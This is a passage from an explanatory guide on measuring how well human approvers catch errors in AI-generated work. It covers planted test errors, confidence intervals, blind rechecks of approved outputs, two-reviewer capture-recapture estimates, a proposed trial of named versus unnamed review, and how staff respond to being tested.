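If approvers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 60%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for luck in a small sample, runs from about 46% to 72%. At those rates, if 60 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, approvers would let between 17 and 32 of them through. Catching 120 of 200 planted errors would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%.

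If 2% of outputs are planted errors, an approver who reviews 60 outputs a day would take more than eight weeks to see 50 planted errors. Ten approvers would together see 50 in about a week. That's enough for a rough estimate of the team's catch rate, but five errors each is far too few to rank individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per screener were enough to separate stronger screeners from weaker ones, provided the fakes weren't too easy. They needed an average of 214 to reach the higher reliability they recommend when a score has consequences for the screener.

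The interval doesn't account for differences between planted and real errors. Suppose the 50 planted errors were 25 wrong names, of which approvers caught 24, and 25 omissions, of which they caught six. If four in five of the AI's real errors are omissions, approvers would catch about 38% of errors in normal work, well below the bottom of the interval.

### Rechecking approved work

Planted errors test the approver, but an organisation also needs to know how many errors remain in the work it releases. It can estimate this by having an expert recheck a random sample of approved outputs without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced this kind of blind check for firearms evidence.

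If a random sample of 300 approved outputs contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. If 1% of all approved outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The rule assumes that the expert finds every error in the sample. If the expert catches only 60%, the limit rises to about 1.7%. A clean sample also doesn't prove that the approver did anything useful, because the AI's work may have been that good before the review.

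To estimate the catch rate, the expert also has to recheck rejected outputs. Suppose an approver rejects 20 of 1,000 outputs, and the expert finds that 15 of the 20 were wrong. If the expert also finds errors in 2% of a sample of the approved outputs, about 20 of the 980 approved outputs are wrong. The approver therefore caught about 15 of 35 errors, or 43%, and rejected five good outputs.

### Estimating the errors that two reviewers missed

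Two reviewers who check the same outputs separately can provide an estimate without anyone knowing the right answers in advance. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60%. If the second also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40, which is the same as:

30 × 24 / 18 = 40

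Together they found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 15 shared errors instead of 18, the estimated total would be 48, and about nine would remain.

The method assumes that one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. In practice, reviewers often miss the same errors. Chen and Howe cite research on visual search in which two people tended to miss the same targets. If the outputs also contained 20 omissions that neither reviewer could notice, the lists and the estimate of 40 would not change, but the true total would be 60, and 24 errors would remain instead of four.

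Choosing reviewers with different expertise reduces shared blind spots, but it can distort the estimate in the other direction. If a lawyer mostly finds legal errors and an accountant mostly finds wrong figures, their lists will barely overlap and the formula will give too high a total. It's safer to make a separate estimate for each type of error.

### Does adding a name help?

These methods can also show whether naming approvers improves their work. An organisation would randomly assign outputs to named or unnamed review and plant the same kinds of errors in both. Before each review, the approver would see on screen whether their name will appear on the finished work. The tools, instructions and time limits would be the same for both.

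If each approver does both kinds of review, differences in ability won't distort the comparison. But habits from named reviews may carry over to unnamed ones and hide some of the effect. Assigning whole teams to one kind of review avoids this, but requires more teams. The results might look like this:

| | Named | Unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 210 of 350 (60%) | 175 of 350 (50%) |
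| Correct outputs rejected | 5% | 2% |
| Average time per output | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |

In this invented example, naming raises the catch rate by ten percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 points. For 1,000 outputs with 60 errors, reviewers would catch six more errors, but they would also send back 28 more good outputs and spend about 17 more hours reviewing. That could be worthwhile for prescriptions but probably not for newsletters.

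*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends stating exactly who took part in a trial, what it compared and how long it lasted. An organisation could report, for example, that in a three-month trial, naming claims handlers on the AI-drafted letters they reviewed increased the share of errors they caught by ten percentage points, compared with leaving them unnamed. It couldn't assume the same effect for doctors, or for the same handlers two years later.

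No published trial appears to have randomly assigned AI output to named and unnamed review, though a company may have run one privately. The closest experiments, on accountability for using automated aids and on reminders of responsibility, did not test the effect of attaching a name.

### Telling reviewers about the tests

Reviewers may feel tricked if they discover their employer has been planting errors. The employer can mostly avoid this by announcing the programme without revealing which items are tests. According to Duke Law, toxicology analysts at the Houston laboratory knew that test cases would make up 5% of their caseload. Staff may also accept the tests more readily if the employer first uses the results to fix workloads and tools. Becker and colleagues note that baggage screeners told researchers the fake threats made their work more engaging.

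Reviewers may also behave differently because they know about the tests. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that being watched changes how readily people report a target. This would distort a one-week audit, because reviewers could relax as soon as it ended. The problem is smaller when tests are continuous and look like ordinary work, because any extra care then applies to the real outputs too. The employer still has to track false rejections, in case reviewers have started objecting to everything.

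Finally, reviewers could learn to recognise the planted errors, though this isn't inevitable. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts in Houston identified only 51 of 901 completed test cases as tests. But at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection of the fakes rose over four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year. An organisation can check for this by comparing how often approvers catch new planted errors and ones it has used before. If they catch 80% of the old ones and 50% of the new ones, 50% is the better guide to how often they catch real errors.
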